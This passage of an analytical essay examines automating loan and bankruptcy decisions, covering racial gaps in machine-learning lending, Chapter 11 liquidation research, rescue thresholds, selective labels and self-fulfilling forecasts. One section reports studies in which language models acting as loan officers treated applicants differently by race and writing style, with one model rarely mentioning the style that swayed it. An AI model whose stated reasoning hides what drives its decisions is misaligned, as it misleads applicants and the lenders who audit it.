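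| Group | Approved: regression | Approved: random forest | Rate gap: regression | Rate gap: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |

The new model would approve more people in every group, and the approval gap between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers would shrink from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The gap in their interest rates would grow from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, or from about $210 to $300 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Whether the new model reduces racial inequality therefore depends on whether inequality is measured by approvals or interest rates. These figures come from simulations based on loans that lenders had already granted, so the direction of the changes is more reliable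 than their exact size.

Hiding race from the model doesn't prevent this unequal effect. Little of the improvement in accuracy comes from inferring an applicant's race from other facts, though a model could in principle do so. When Fuster and colleagues added race to the regression, accuracy rose by less than 8% of the gain they got from switching to the random forest without race. Most of the unequal effect comes from the random forest's ability to fit the relation between ordinary financial facts and default.

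Removing prejudice from lending decisions doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on human and algorithmic credit decisions, reports that race-blind government underwriting systems in the United States are less likely to approve minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and larger debts. Measurable differences in risk also explain most of the racial gap in lenders' own refusals. A gap of one or two percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of it.

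Whether this clears the lenders depends on how one views the risk factors. Credit records mostly show how people repaid earlier loans, so someone whom lenders have never accepted has no way to build a good one. Koide reports that nearly 50 million US adults can't be scored by the most common models, and that Black consumers are almost twice as likely as White consumers to have no score or a poor one. Better data may help these applicants more than a better model would. Koide considers bank-account data promising because it shows income and regular bills. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Explaining Explainability* that newer kinds of data could help recent immigrants and refugees, though they don't present this as a measured result.

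### Language models as loan officers

A bank could also give the application to a general-purpose language model and ask for a decision. In published tests, such models have predicted default poorly. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared language models not trained for the task with LightGBM, a standard machine-learning program. LightGBM was more accurate, and combining it with the language models brought no meaningful gain. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) began by asking GPT to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict its own repayment. The AUC was 50.5%, about as good as tossing a coin. This first prompt was deliberately simple, so a carefully prepared model might do better.

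Findings on racial bias in language models vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models recommended different mortgage rates for simulated applicants who differed only in race, and the differences were larger with a short prompt than with a detailed one. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarises research in which models from three leading firms recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model made fair mortgage decisions despite bias in its internal workings. A disparity removed by one sentence in the instructions could return if someone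 later edits them without knowing why that sentence is there.

A lender would think to test an automated system for racial bias, but might not think to test whether writing style affects its decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which an applicant wanted $73,937 for a holiday. When he wrote casually, the model treated the holiday as a serious warning sign and rejected him, but when he made the same request in formal English, it judged the risk very low and approved him. In a separate test on 2,191 loan applications, the model Gemma 3 12B favoured flawless English over English with errors by 3.5 percentage points. It mentioned the quality of the language in only 1% of its written reasoning, so a bank that checked that reasoning for signs of bias would almost never have found this one. Gemma 3 12B is a small model, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

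### Does higher accuracy justify delegation?

If a bank knows that its automated system makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers and costs no more, but keeps the officers in charge, some applicants will suffer mistakes that the bank could have prevented. The bank would need a better reason for that than habit. The car-loan result amounts to about 160 fewer defaults per 10,000 loans, so anyone who insists on human underwriters in that market has to explain what the borrowers who default as a result get in return.

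I think this argument is strong, in the sense that it shifts the burden of proof onto the people who oppose delegation.

On simple, low-risk car loans, the machine did only about as well as the underwriters, so the case for automating those decisions rests on cost and speed. Where the machine did better, the bank should compare it with the best human process the bank could realistically run, not with underwriters who have a reason to pursue risky loans. Jansen and colleagues cite research in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations, so people and machines together may decide better than either alone.

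An average error rate also doesn't show who is wrongly refused. Suppose 1,000 applicants would all repay, and 100 of them are recent immigrants. Loan officers wrongly refuse 100 applicants, spread evenly, so 10 are immigrants. A new system wrongly refuses only 80, but 60 of them are immigrants, so an immigrant's risk of wrongful refusal rises from 10% to 60%. The duty to use the better decider gives those 60 people no reason to accept the change. The same reasoning can favour the automated system, because human errors fall unevenly too, as the pandemic loans showed. In either case the bank needs error rates for each group, but it can't fully measure them when it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.

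Several lenders can also wrongly refuse the same person. If five banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five use the same model and cut-off, one in ten is. Each bank is equally accurate in both cases. Loan officers fall between the two, since they read similar files and share some prejudices.

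A bank could hardly ever repeat the experiment with large business loans to check whether the results carry over. A lender needs more than 20,000 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a difference as small as the one in car-loan defaults. A bank that handles 20 large distressed borrowers a year would need over a thousand years to reach that number. Even if a system cut serious mistakes from 30% of cases to 20%, confirming the improvement would take nearly 600 cases, or almost thirty years, and the bank would have replaced the system many times by then. The bank would have just as much trouble proving that its credit committee makes good decisions.

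Large failures also tend to come in recessions, when the past is a poor guide. Koide warns that machine-learning models may quickly become less accurate when economic conditions change, because they can fit their original data too closely. Khoei's *When Models Fail* examines whether the way automated underwriting performed during the COVID-19 shock helps explain why car lenders still differ widely in how much they automate. People also misjudge unfamiliar conditions, but a loan committee can at least discuss new information, such as the news that all of its largest borrower's customers have closed for a month.

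Finally, default is a reasonable measure of success for a €5,000 loan but a poor one in the manufacturer's case. The bank is repaid in full even if a viable firm closes, so a system trained on the bank's losses would count the closure as a good decision.

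## Could a model decide which firms should survive?

A model could probably help courts and creditors work out which failing firms are worth rescuing, because the evidence suggests that their current choices are often bad. But it can't determine what a rescue should achieve. For a firm like the steel-fittings manufacturer, the main question is whether it is worth more open or closed. Once someone decides to rescue or close the firm, only the value of the chosen option can be observed.

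### The court statistician

In the United States, a firm in financial trouble can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. It keeps operating while a court supervises its negotiations with creditors, and the case ends in a reorganisation, a sale or a liquidation. *Do the right firms survive bankruptcy?* (Antill, 2022) estimated how often these cases end in the wrong outcome, defined as the one that brings creditors less money in total.

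Antill measured how liquidation affects what creditors recover by comparing judges. US courts assign each case at random to one of the judges in a district, and some judges allow liquidation more readily than others. Comparing liquidated firms directly with survivors would be misleading, because the liquidated firms were probably in worse shape to begin with. In a made-up example, 30 of one judge's 100 cases end in liquidation, and 50 of another's. Creditors recover an average of 60 cents per dollar owed in the first judge's cases and 56 in the second's. Both judges received the same mix of firms, so the 20 extra liquidations probably explain the gap. If the firms are equally large, an average loss of 4 cents per dollar across 100 firms works out to an average of 20 cents per dollar for each of the 20 extra liquidations.

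Antill built this comparison into a Roy model, which economists use when people choose between two options and only the result of the chosen one is recorded. The model gives each firm an expected recovery if it is liquidated and another if it survives. Antill found that large US firms were often liquidated when reorganisation would have paid creditors more, and he estimated that this cost billions of dollars a year. According to his 2019 summary of the work, very few firms survived when liquidation would have paid more.

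In that summary, "liquidation" includes the sale of a whole working business. A wrong liquidation can therefore mean that the creditors accepted too little for a firm whose staff kept working under a new owner.

The costly cases were concentrated in "363 sales", named after a section of the Code, in which managers sell assets or the entire firm with the judge's approval but without a creditors' vote. Antill suggests that some managers may sell to please senior lenders, who get paid first, or to secure jobs with the buyer. He says this explanation fits the pattern but doesn't claim to have proved it.

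Antill then imagined that the courts hired a statistician. When a firm filed, the statistician would enter the facts available at that point into the fitted model, compare the expected recoveries from the two options and recommend the option with the higher recovery. Antill estimates that this would greatly raise creditors' average recovery.

The weight this deserves depends on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that judges affect recoveries only through the choice between liquidation and survival. If the judges who allow more liquidations also let cases drag on, the estimated losses from liquidation will include losses caused by delay. Another is that the model's equations accurately describe outcomes that never happened. The statistician's success is also a simulation, scored with the same model used to identify the courts' mistakes. If that model overestimates the value of survival,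 both the success and the mistakes will be exaggerated.

What creditors recover is hard to measure. *Bankruptcy Fire Sales*, by LoPucki and Doherty, compared what creditors get from selling large companies with what they get from reorganising them, and found that sales did worse. *Bankruptcy Noir* replied that a sale has an explicit price, while creditors in a Chapter 11 reorganisation typically receive new debt or shares whose value has to be estimated. Seth (2024), in *Do rights offerings reduce bargaining complexity in Chapter 11?*, cites research by Demiroglu, Franks and Lewis that found large errors in courts' valuations of reorganised firms. Such errors can cause the wrong firms to be rescued or closed. They strengthen the case for better forecasts, but they also make it harder to know whether a forecast was right.

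If conflicts of interest cause the bad liquidations, there are remedies other than a model. One is to give creditors a vote on 363 sales. Another, which Seth studied, is the rights offering, in which a bankrupt firm offers some of its creditors or owners the right to buy shares in the reorganised business and uses the money to pay off senior lenders. Junior creditors who believe in the firm can invest in it, so the court depends less on its own estimate of the firm's value. Seth estimates that rights offerings raise creditors' total recovery by about 31% and shorten cases by about three months. But her cases are large listed companies, and hedge funds and private equity firms usually propose and underwrite the offerings. A manufacturer with 120 employees is unlikely to attract such investors.

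### What becomes of a closed plant

In *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy*, Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson (2019) studied what happened to bankrupt firms' buildings rather than to their creditors. Their sample was 28,000 US firms that filed for Chapter 11 between 1992 and 2005 and together employed almost 4.7 million people. Judges moved about 40% of these firms into Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells everything. Bernstein and colleagues also used the random assignment of judges, and checked whether the old firm or a new one occupied each site five years later.

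Liquidation made a site 17.4 percentage points less likely to be in use, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points. The gap disappeared within five years where many local firms could use the building, because new occupants moved in, but it exceeded 30 points where few could. The gap reached 45 points in counties where small businesses had poor access to bank loans and was close to zero where they had good access.

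If a restaurant on a busy street closes, another business will probably rent the site. But a plant equipped to make fittings for farm machinery may stand empty if the town has no similar employer. A model could take local demand into account, since Bernstein and colleagues calculated their measure of it from ordinary records of which industries operate in each county.

If courts routinely kept hopeless firms alive, forcing those firms to close should have put their premises to better use, at least where new occupants were easy to find. Bernstein and colleagues found no evidence of this. However, they warn that an occupied building isn't necessarily used efficiently, and they did not account for legal fees, creditors' recoveries or what happened to the workers.

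They also estimate that 58% of firms would stay in reorganisation under the most lenient judge but go into liquidation under the strictest. For firms with 101 to 1,000 employees, a group that would include the manufacturer, the figure is 52%. Most judges are far from either extreme, so chance decides far fewer cases in practice. Even so, drawing a judge who is stricter by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, raises a firm's probability of liquidation by about 7.5 percentage points, from an average of 41%.

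A model that treated identical firms identically would end this lottery, which is an argument in its favour. It would also end the disagreement among judges that allowed researchers to measure the effects of liquidation. If every court followed the same program, nobody could repeat these studies to check the program's decisions for mistakes.

### A viability test at the start

Schwarcz (2025), in *Bankruptcy’s Redistributive Policies*, wants courts to test a firm's viability when a Chapter 11 case opens and to liquidate the firm immediately if it is unlikely to reorganise successfully. This would save the cost of a long case that ends in liquidation anyway. It would also prevent a court from approving a weak plan because everyone has spent so much on it. Managers might also take fewer reckless risks before bankruptcy if they couldn't count on Chapter 11 to protect their jobs.

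Schwarcz thinks US law is biased against liquidation, which seems to contradict Antill. He points to the many firms that return to bankruptcy after a supposedly successful reorganisation. But a failed rescue doesn't prove that attempting it was a mistake, because a rescue with a 60% chance of success may be well worth trying and will still fail four times in ten. Antill's results are stronger evidence about total recovery in large cases, but they are less informative about how managers behave before a firm files, and they may not apply to small firms. Morrison, who studied small businesses in one US court, notes that most small firms that try to reorganise end in liquidation, and that many observers suspect the process lets them linger.

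A predictive model could run Schwarcz's test cheaply, but the word "unlikely" needs a number. Take a firm that owes its creditors €80 million. Liquidating it now would bring them €40 million. A successful rescue would be worth €70 million to them, and a failed one €25 million, because losses and fees would use up assets in the meantime. If p is the chance of success, a rescue is worth attempting when

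70p + 25(1 − p) > 40, which means p > 33%.

A test that treated anything below 50% as unlikely would close a firm with a 45% chance of success. Rescuing that firm is worth €45.25 million on average, so closing it would cost creditors more than €5 million even though the test's forecast was perfectly accurate. The right cut-off depends on what creditors could gain or lose in each case.

A court that decides at the outset also has the least information. Suppose that waiting three months costs €2 million whatever happens, but reveals whether the rescue will work. A firm with a 30% chance would then be worth 0.3 × 68 + 0.7 × 38 = €47 million, compared with €40 million if the court closed it at once. Real courts don't learn that much in three months, and a failing firm can lose money much faster. But in a sample of cases Bernstein and colleagues examined, courts took a median of four months to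 decide whether the firm would stay in Chapter 11. A model could also use those months to revise its estimate as new orders and payments came in.

### Who the decision is for

The 33% threshold is based on the assumption that the aim is to get creditors as much money as possible. Antill's study takes this standard from the creditors' bargain view, which the American legal scholars Thomas Jackson and Douglas Baird developed in the 1980s. The view starts from what creditors would agree to if they could all meet before the firm got into trouble. If each creditor seized what it could, they might break up a firm that was worth more whole. They would therefore accept a collective procedure that chose the option with the highest total value, and then share the proceeds according to their existing rights.

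The best argument for this view concerns solvent firms. A profitable company can close a plant and owe its workers only what employment law requires. If an insolvency court gave workers further protection against closure, their security would depend on whether their employer was in debt. Owners and lenders would also have a reason to steer firms into or out of court to get the rule they preferred. Jackson and Baird reason that if a country wants to protect towns from plant closures, it should do so for every closure. Lenders who expect to recover more can also charge less, which helps firms that never fail.

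Elizabeth Warren, a bankruptcy scholar before she became a US senator, argued that insolvency law should consider workers, suppliers and towns as well as creditors. The law applies when there isn't enough money for everyone, so it determines who bears the loss, and a closure also imposes losses on people the firm owes nothing. In her view, asking only what creditors would have agreed to leaves out the people who most needed a say.

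Steffek (2024), in *A Story of Two Holy Grails*, describes how Warren and her fellow scholar Jay Westbrook distinguished creditors by how well they can adjust their terms to the risk that a firm will fail. This distinction gives their side its strongest argument. A bank can set its interest rate to match the risk of a particular borrower, while a supplier can only charge all its customers a little more. Someone injured by the firm's lorry had no chance to set terms, and the machinist at the manufacturer had little. Steffek expects AI services to help small businesses, and perhaps employees, protect themselves in their contracts, but he accepts that people who became creditors involuntarily will always need the law to protect them.

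Concern for the public has a long history in US insolvency law. Schwarcz traces it to the railway failures of the late nineteenth century, when breaking up a line would have cut off whole regions and destroyed the value of the network. He suspects that lawmakers then took a protection that made sense for railways and extended it to ordinary companies. He may be right about the history, but a town whose only large employer is a factory might still need similar protection.

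Warren's view is harder to turn into a program. Court records show what creditors recover, but nobody records a town's loss in one place. Developers may therefore choose creditor recovery simply because they have the data for it. Schwarcz doubts that anyone can accurately quantify and compare all the costs and benefits to debtors and creditors in bankruptcy, let alone those to everyone else. But leaving the town's loss out of the calculation amounts to estimating it at zero.

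### A firm with a 30% chance

Suppose now that closing the firm in the example costs its workers and its town €10 million, whether it closes today or after a failed rescue. Liquidation is then worth 40 − 10 = €30 million and a failed rescue 25 − 10 = €15 million, while a successful rescue is still worth €70 million. A rescue is worth attempting when

70p + 15(1 − p) > 30, which means p > 27%.

A firm with a 30% chance of recovery falls between the two thresholds. For the creditors, a rescue is worth €38.5 million on average, less than the €40 million they would get from liquidation today. If the effects on the workers and the town also count, a rescue is worth €31.5 million, compared with €30 million for liquidation. The forecast is the same in both cases, so whether the firm is rescued depends on the choice of objective.

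The table applies other objectives to the same firm. The senior lender in the first row is owed €40 million and gets paid first. The calculation excludes interest.

| What the decision-maker counts | A rescue is worth trying above | A firm with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The senior lender's recovery | No chance is high enough | Closes |
| All creditors' recovery | 33% | Closes |
| Creditors, plus a €10 million loss from any closure | 27% | Gets its rescue |
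| The same, plus €5 million that suppliers lose if a rescue fails | 33% | Closes |
| Creditors, plus a €30 million loss from any closure | 20% | Gets its rescue |

Counting more people doesn't always favour rescue. In the fourth row, suppliers keep delivering on credit during the rescue and lose €5 million if it fails, which moves the threshold back to the creditors' threshold. A failed rescue only postpones the town's loss, so a firm with no chance of recovery isn't worth rescuing, however large that loss is.

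Like the manufacturer's bank, the senior lender gets all its money back if the firm closes. Its interest differs far more from that of the creditors as a group than the group's interest differs from the public's. Jackson and Warren would both object to a system that the senior lender had set up to maximise its own recovery. If Antill is right about why 363 sales go badly, a senior lender putting its own recovery first is also the more common problem in practice.

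The interests of creditors and the public conflict over relatively few firms. If chances of recovery were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only about 6 in every 100 firms like this one would fall between 27% and 33%, the range where the two objectives lead to different decisions. Better forecasts could help many of the others under either objective. If a judge puts a firm's chance at 20% when it is 45%, closing it is a mistake by both the creditors' standard and the town's. The strongest case for using a model is that it could prevent errors like this one without anyone having to settle what insolvency law is for.

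For the firms in between, a model can still estimate how long 300 laid-off workers will be unemployed and how much they will lose, say €6 million of the €10 million. But it can't forecast whether a euro lost by a machinist should count the same as a euro lost by a bank. Counting the workers' losses double would lower the threshold from 27% to 25%. Someone who thinks unemployment insurance already deals with those losses would leave them out, which would raise the threshold. People who agree on every prediction could therefore still disagree about whether the firm should survive.

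### When many firms fail at once

A closure also affects firms outside the case. *Crisis Interventions in Corporate Insolvency* (Antill and Clayton, 2024) models an economy in which banks choose whether to liquidate or rescue insolvent borrowers. When banks sell the assets of many firms at once, prices fall and every bank recovers less. If selling one more firm's machines costs the creditors of fifty other firms €100,000 each, the total loss is €5 million. The bank making the sale has no reason to consider that loss, so this effect is a reason for fewer liquidations.

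Credit markets can instead lead banks to rescue too many firms. A rescue uses money that the bank could have lent to a healthy firm. With less bank lending available, healthy firms offer higher interest to borrow directly from households, so banks have to pay households more too. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of the loans that banks use as collateral for their own borrowing, so all banks can borrow and lend less. Each bank ignores its own small contribution to this problem when it decides whether to rescue a firm.

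The state of the economy determines which effect is stronger. In the model, a government should encourage liquidation when firms have heavy losses, high debts or low productivity. Steep discounts on liquidated assets can also be a reason to encourage liquidation, a result Antill and Clayton find surprising. Once prices are very low, another sale barely reduces what banks recover, while the shortage of bank lending is more serious.

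Antill and Clayton use this to explain why governments have responded to crises in opposite ways. In the early 2000s Japan pressed its banks to deal with bad loans, in effect subsidising liquidation, while most proposals in the United States during the pandemic aimed to keep firms alive. Japanese companies had more debt, lower productivity and lower profits than American ones, all of which favour liquidation in the model. The comparison makes the theory plausible, but two crises are too few to test it well.

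A model that examines one firm at a time will miss all of this, however good its forecast of that firm. In Antill and Clayton's model, a government can correct the banks' choices with a single tax or subsidy on liquidations, without knowing anything about individual firms. In the earlier example, a €5 million tax on immediate liquidation would lower the creditors' threshold from 33% to 22%, and a €5 million subsidy would raise it to 44%. Antill and Clayton's results suggest that an automated system could estimate each firm's chances while the government sets the tax or subsidy. Someone would have to update it when conditions changed, perhaps within weeks.

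### Objectives that nobody writes down

People who favour automation can reply that judges and creditors already pursue objectives without stating them. According to *Bankruptcy as Filtering Failure*, US judges lean towards reorganisation when a firm has more employees or operates closer to the judge's district. Warren might approve of the concern for employees. The preference for nearby firms is much harder to defend, since losing a job is just as hard for a worker in another state.

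The reply is a good one. When a judge rescues a firm with a 30% chance of recovery, a creditor who wants to challenge her decision can't tell whether she put a value on the jobs or overestimated the firm's chances. If a system reports a 30% chance and a €10 million allowance for closure, an accountant can dispute the forecast, and a union or a bank can dispute the allowance.

That advantage disappears if developers train a model to copy past outcomes. *Bankruptcy Resolution* (2024) presents a statistical model of which firms survive Chapter 11, using factors such as the characteristics of the judge, the case and the location. Such a model may predict survival well, and could be useful to a lender. But if judges favour local firms, the model will give those firms better odds, and a court that treated the odds as a measure of viability would repeat the favouritism. Steffek similarly notes that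 programs for predicting court decisions are meant to forecast what a real court will do, not what an ideal court would do.

Stating the objective also has drawbacks. A vague law lets people who disagree about its purpose accept the same procedure, and a judge can respond to something no one anticipated, such as a failing firm that is the only supplier of a part for the region's ambulances. If the allowance for closure is wrong, a program will apply the same wrong figure to every firm, whereas judges' mistakes partly offset one another. These are reasons to let courts depart from the figure in unusual cases, but they don't justify hiding it, because the creditors and workers who lose from a decision have an interest in knowing what it was meant to achieve.

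Whoever chooses the figure also needs the authority to do so. Discussing whether AI could write insolvency law, Steffek argues that it "cannot legitimately set the policy". His objection would hold even if a system proposed a sensible figure, because the workers and creditors bound by it could still ask who had agreed to it. A legislature can answer that question, and a court applying a statute can answer it less directly, but a software supplier can't. Yet if a court buys a system that maximises creditors' recovery and nobody discusses the setting, the supplier has in practice chosen the 33% threshold, and the firm with a 30% chance closes.

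## What can the system not know when it decides?

Every estimate of a borrower's prospects relies on past cases, which leaves five sources of uncertainty. Failures are rare, so most warnings are false alarms. Nobody sees how a refused borrower would have repaid. A forecast can help cause the failure it predicts. Crises don't resemble the years before them. And lenders who rely on the same model make the same mistakes about the same people. Loan officers and judges have all of these problems too. Automation tends to make self-fulfilling forecasts and shared mistakes worse, because one model can influence many lenders at once. It could make it easier to find out how refused borrowers would have repaid, but only if lenders were willing to pay for that information.

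### 1,140 warnings for 200 failures

Suppose 200 of 10,000 firms will fail in the coming year. A model catches 80% of them, or 160 firms. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, or 980 firms. Of the 1,140 firms it flags, 160 will fail, so a flagged firm has about a 14% chance of failing. A credit officer who has heard that the model catches 80% of failures may think that chance is 80%.

The false alarms outnumber the failures because there are 49 sound firms for every failing one, so even a modest error rate among sound firms produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy obscures this, since a model that never flagged any firm would classify 98% of them correctly, compared with 89.8% for this one.

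The flag is still informative. A flagged firm has a 14% chance of failing, seven times the average, while fewer than 1 in 200 unflagged firms will fail. Whether 14% is high enough to act on depends on what the bank plans to do. It easily justifies a phone call to the owner, but not calling in the loan of a firm like the steel-fittings manufacturer, whose creditors as a group gain from waiting whenever the chance of recovery is above 25%. If the flag were all the bank knew, it would put that chance at 86%.

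A bank can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but it will then miss more failures. It can also add a second check. If an officer reviews all 1,140 files, clears 90% of the sound firms and keeps 80% of the failing ones on the list, 226 firms remain, of which 128, or 57%, will fail. But the bank now misses 72 of the 200 failures instead of 40. The second check works this well only if the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. An officer who reads the same outdated accounts will mostly repeat the model's mistakes.

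Human forecasters have the same difficulty. An auditor who doubts that a US public company will last another year can issue a "going concern opinion", a formal warning that the company must disclose. In older US research, only about 10% of the companies that received one filed for bankruptcy within a year. The bank can at least calculate a model's error rate and print it next to the flag, which is harder to do for an officer's hunch. But a model can screen all 10,000 firms every night, so a bank whose staff used to have doubts about a few dozen firms may now have over a thousand warnings to deal with.

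### The outcomes nobody sees

A lender that refuses a stallholder a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it, and nobody finds out whether a firm would have recovered if a court liquidates it. Computer scientists call this the "selective labels" problem. It affects both building and testing a model, since the lender can only use data from the loans it granted.

Lenders rarely find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain through a fully automated process, was an exception. It approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

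The company's system was useful, but it also refused some people who would have repaid. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If the two samples are comparable, a rough calculation from these figures implies that 16 to 27% of the refused applicants would have repaid and the rest would have defaulted. In the company's ordinary records, those who would have repaid look the same as the other refused applicants.

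When a model was tested only on accepted loans, the estimate of its AUC, which measures how well it ranks borrowers by risk, was typically off by about 12 percentage points. A method that also used the refused applicants' details, with rough estimates of their risk, cut the error to about one point. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the usual test predicted that about 1% of newly accepted loans would go bad, but about 21% did. Such a test would give a bank very little evidence to justify delegating loan decisions to the model.

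Lenders often guess how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes lenders estimating the missing outcomes from accepted applicants, or giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. But refused applicants may differ from accepted ones in ways that the data don't show. For example, a loan officer may refuse one of two stallholders with identical records because she knows of a recent court judgment against him. The other stallholder's repayments are then a poor guide to how the refused one would have repaid. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

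The Monedo data support modest expectations for guessing how refused applicants would have repaid. A simple version of the technique, which counts every refused applicant as a default, lowered the AUC from 79.8% to 66.8%. Kozodoi and colleagues' method, which guesses outcomes for only a few carefully chosen refused applicants, raised it from 79.8% to 81.7%. Three of the five researchers worked for Monedo at the time, but they don't oversell the result. They conclude that lenders have more to gain from testing their models better than from improving these guesses.

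Retraining on new loans can entrench the problem instead of correcting it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simple example, which can easily be adapted to lending. Of 100 traders, 90 take cash and 10 take cards, and all 100 would repay a loan. The lender's first model slightly favours card payments, so it lends only to the 10, who all repay. The model has just one setting, so raising card traders' scores lowers cash traders' scores. Retraining it on the 10 repaid loans therefore pushes the cash traders' scores as low as they can go, even though no cash trader has ever defaulted. Real models are more flexible, but the example shows that a lender can go badly wrong without any prejudice or false data.

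Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each refused applicant a range of plausible repayment chances, such as 50 to 90%, and choosing the model that does best in the worst case within those ranges. In their simulated lending tests, this came close to what a lender that knew every applicant's outcome could achieve. But a lender that has never lent to anyone like the cash traders has no basis for giving them a range narrower than 0 to 100%.

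A bank that assigned applications to its officers at random could use differences in their strictness to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, as Antill used differences among judges. If one model decides every case, the bank has to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse to get that evidence.

This need not cost much. The lender in the earlier example refused 200 of its 1,000 applicants, of whom 150 would have repaid a €5,000 loan. Approving all 200 would have cost it €100,000. Approving ten of them at random would cost about €5,000 on average, or 2.3% of the €219,200 it earns on the loans it grants anyway. After twenty rounds, it would have 200 outcomes that its records would otherwise lack. Software is well suited to this because it can choose applicants at random and track the results. A loan officer would find it hard to approve someone she expects to default,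 and any exceptions she made wouldn't be random.

Some borrowers would be harmed too. Two or three of every ten would default, and at Monedo most would have. The lender can limit the harm by making these loans small or by choosing among applicants just below the cut-off. It can also favour applicants whose risk it is most unsure about, which computer scientists call optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a study of hiring at a large US company in which such a program selected a more demographically diverse group than programs that picked the candidates with the highest estimates, because the estimates for candidates from minority backgrounds were more uncertain.

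None of this carries over easily to large firms. No bank is going to refinance a random sample of manufacturers that it considers hopeless.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

If every lender sees the flags on the 1,140 firms and stops lending to them, and 30% of the 980 sound firms can't replace their credit, then 294 sound firms fail.

| | Nobody reacts to the flags | All lenders leave the flagged firms |
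|---|---|---|
| Flagged firms | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Flagged firms that fail | 160 | 454 |
| Share of flags that look right | 14% | 40% |
| All failures among the 10,000 | 200 | 494 |
| Share of failures the model seems to catch | 80% | 92% |

Both measures now make the model look much better than it is. The whole improvement comes from 294 firms that would have survived if nobody had seen the forecast. This can happen even if every lender acts sensibly, because a lender that thinks a firm is sound still has good reason to leave if it expects the others to.

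*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would always change the economy enough to invalidate itself. In the 1950s, other economists answered that a forecast can remain true after it is published. As long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces.

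There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose lenders leave any firm whose published risk of failure is above 20%. If a rating agency publishes a 14% risk for the flagged firms, lenders stay and 14% of the firms fail. If it publishes 40%, lenders leave and 40% fail. Both forecasts are accurate. Data can't settle which one the agency should publish, because the agency's choice determines how many firms fail.

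The modern work on machine learning starts from a similar case. In the example that Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use, a bank estimates that an applicant is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. To see what retraining does, take borrowers with a 10% risk of default at the normal rate, and suppose that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point of real risk. If p is the predicted risk in per cent, then

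actual risk = 10 + p/2.

A prediction of 10% produces a default rate of 15%. The bank retrains its model and predicts 15%, which produces 17.5%, and so on until the prediction and the default rate meet at 20%. The prediction is now accurate, but it causes half of the risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if people's circumstances respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Here each percentage point of prediction adds only half a point of risk, but if it added a full point or more, the prediction would keep climbing.

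Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the resting point to an echo chamber, because the data the bank collects there give it no reason to doubt the model. They also say a model can become accurate through learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or through steering, which means pushing the world towards a state in which the model's predictions come true. In the table, 40% of flags look right. Learning accounts for 14 of those percentage points and steering for the other 26.

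*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that a loan may lower the risk of default by giving the borrower cash, or raise it by adding to her debts. Interest rates can also change who applies. In the stylised credit market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), high rates mostly drive away the safer borrowers, so the next model trains on a riskier group. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that borrowers may also rearrange their finances to get a better score from the model, which then stops working.

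The best real evidence comes from going concern opinions, which are auditors' warnings that a company may not survive. After a company discloses one, its lenders may cut its credit lines or charge it more. Companies with such a warning do go bankrupt more often, but this may be because auditors see confidential documents and know which companies are going to fail. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 20,000 observations of listed US firms to estimate the effect of a warning under a range of assumptions about what auditors privately know. It concludes that, under plausible assumptions about that knowledge, there is evidence that warnings cause some bankruptcies. The method also assumes that a warning never prevents a bankruptcy, so it couldn't have detected firms that a warning saved.

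*Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* compares distressed companies that received a warning with others that didn't, and likewise finds more bankruptcies among those that were warned. The gap widened around the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the US law that followed them, but not during the global financial crisis. This comparison is more open to the objection that auditors had warned the companies in the worst condition. Together, the two studies make it likely that the effect exists, but they don't support any particular figure, such as the 30% in the example.

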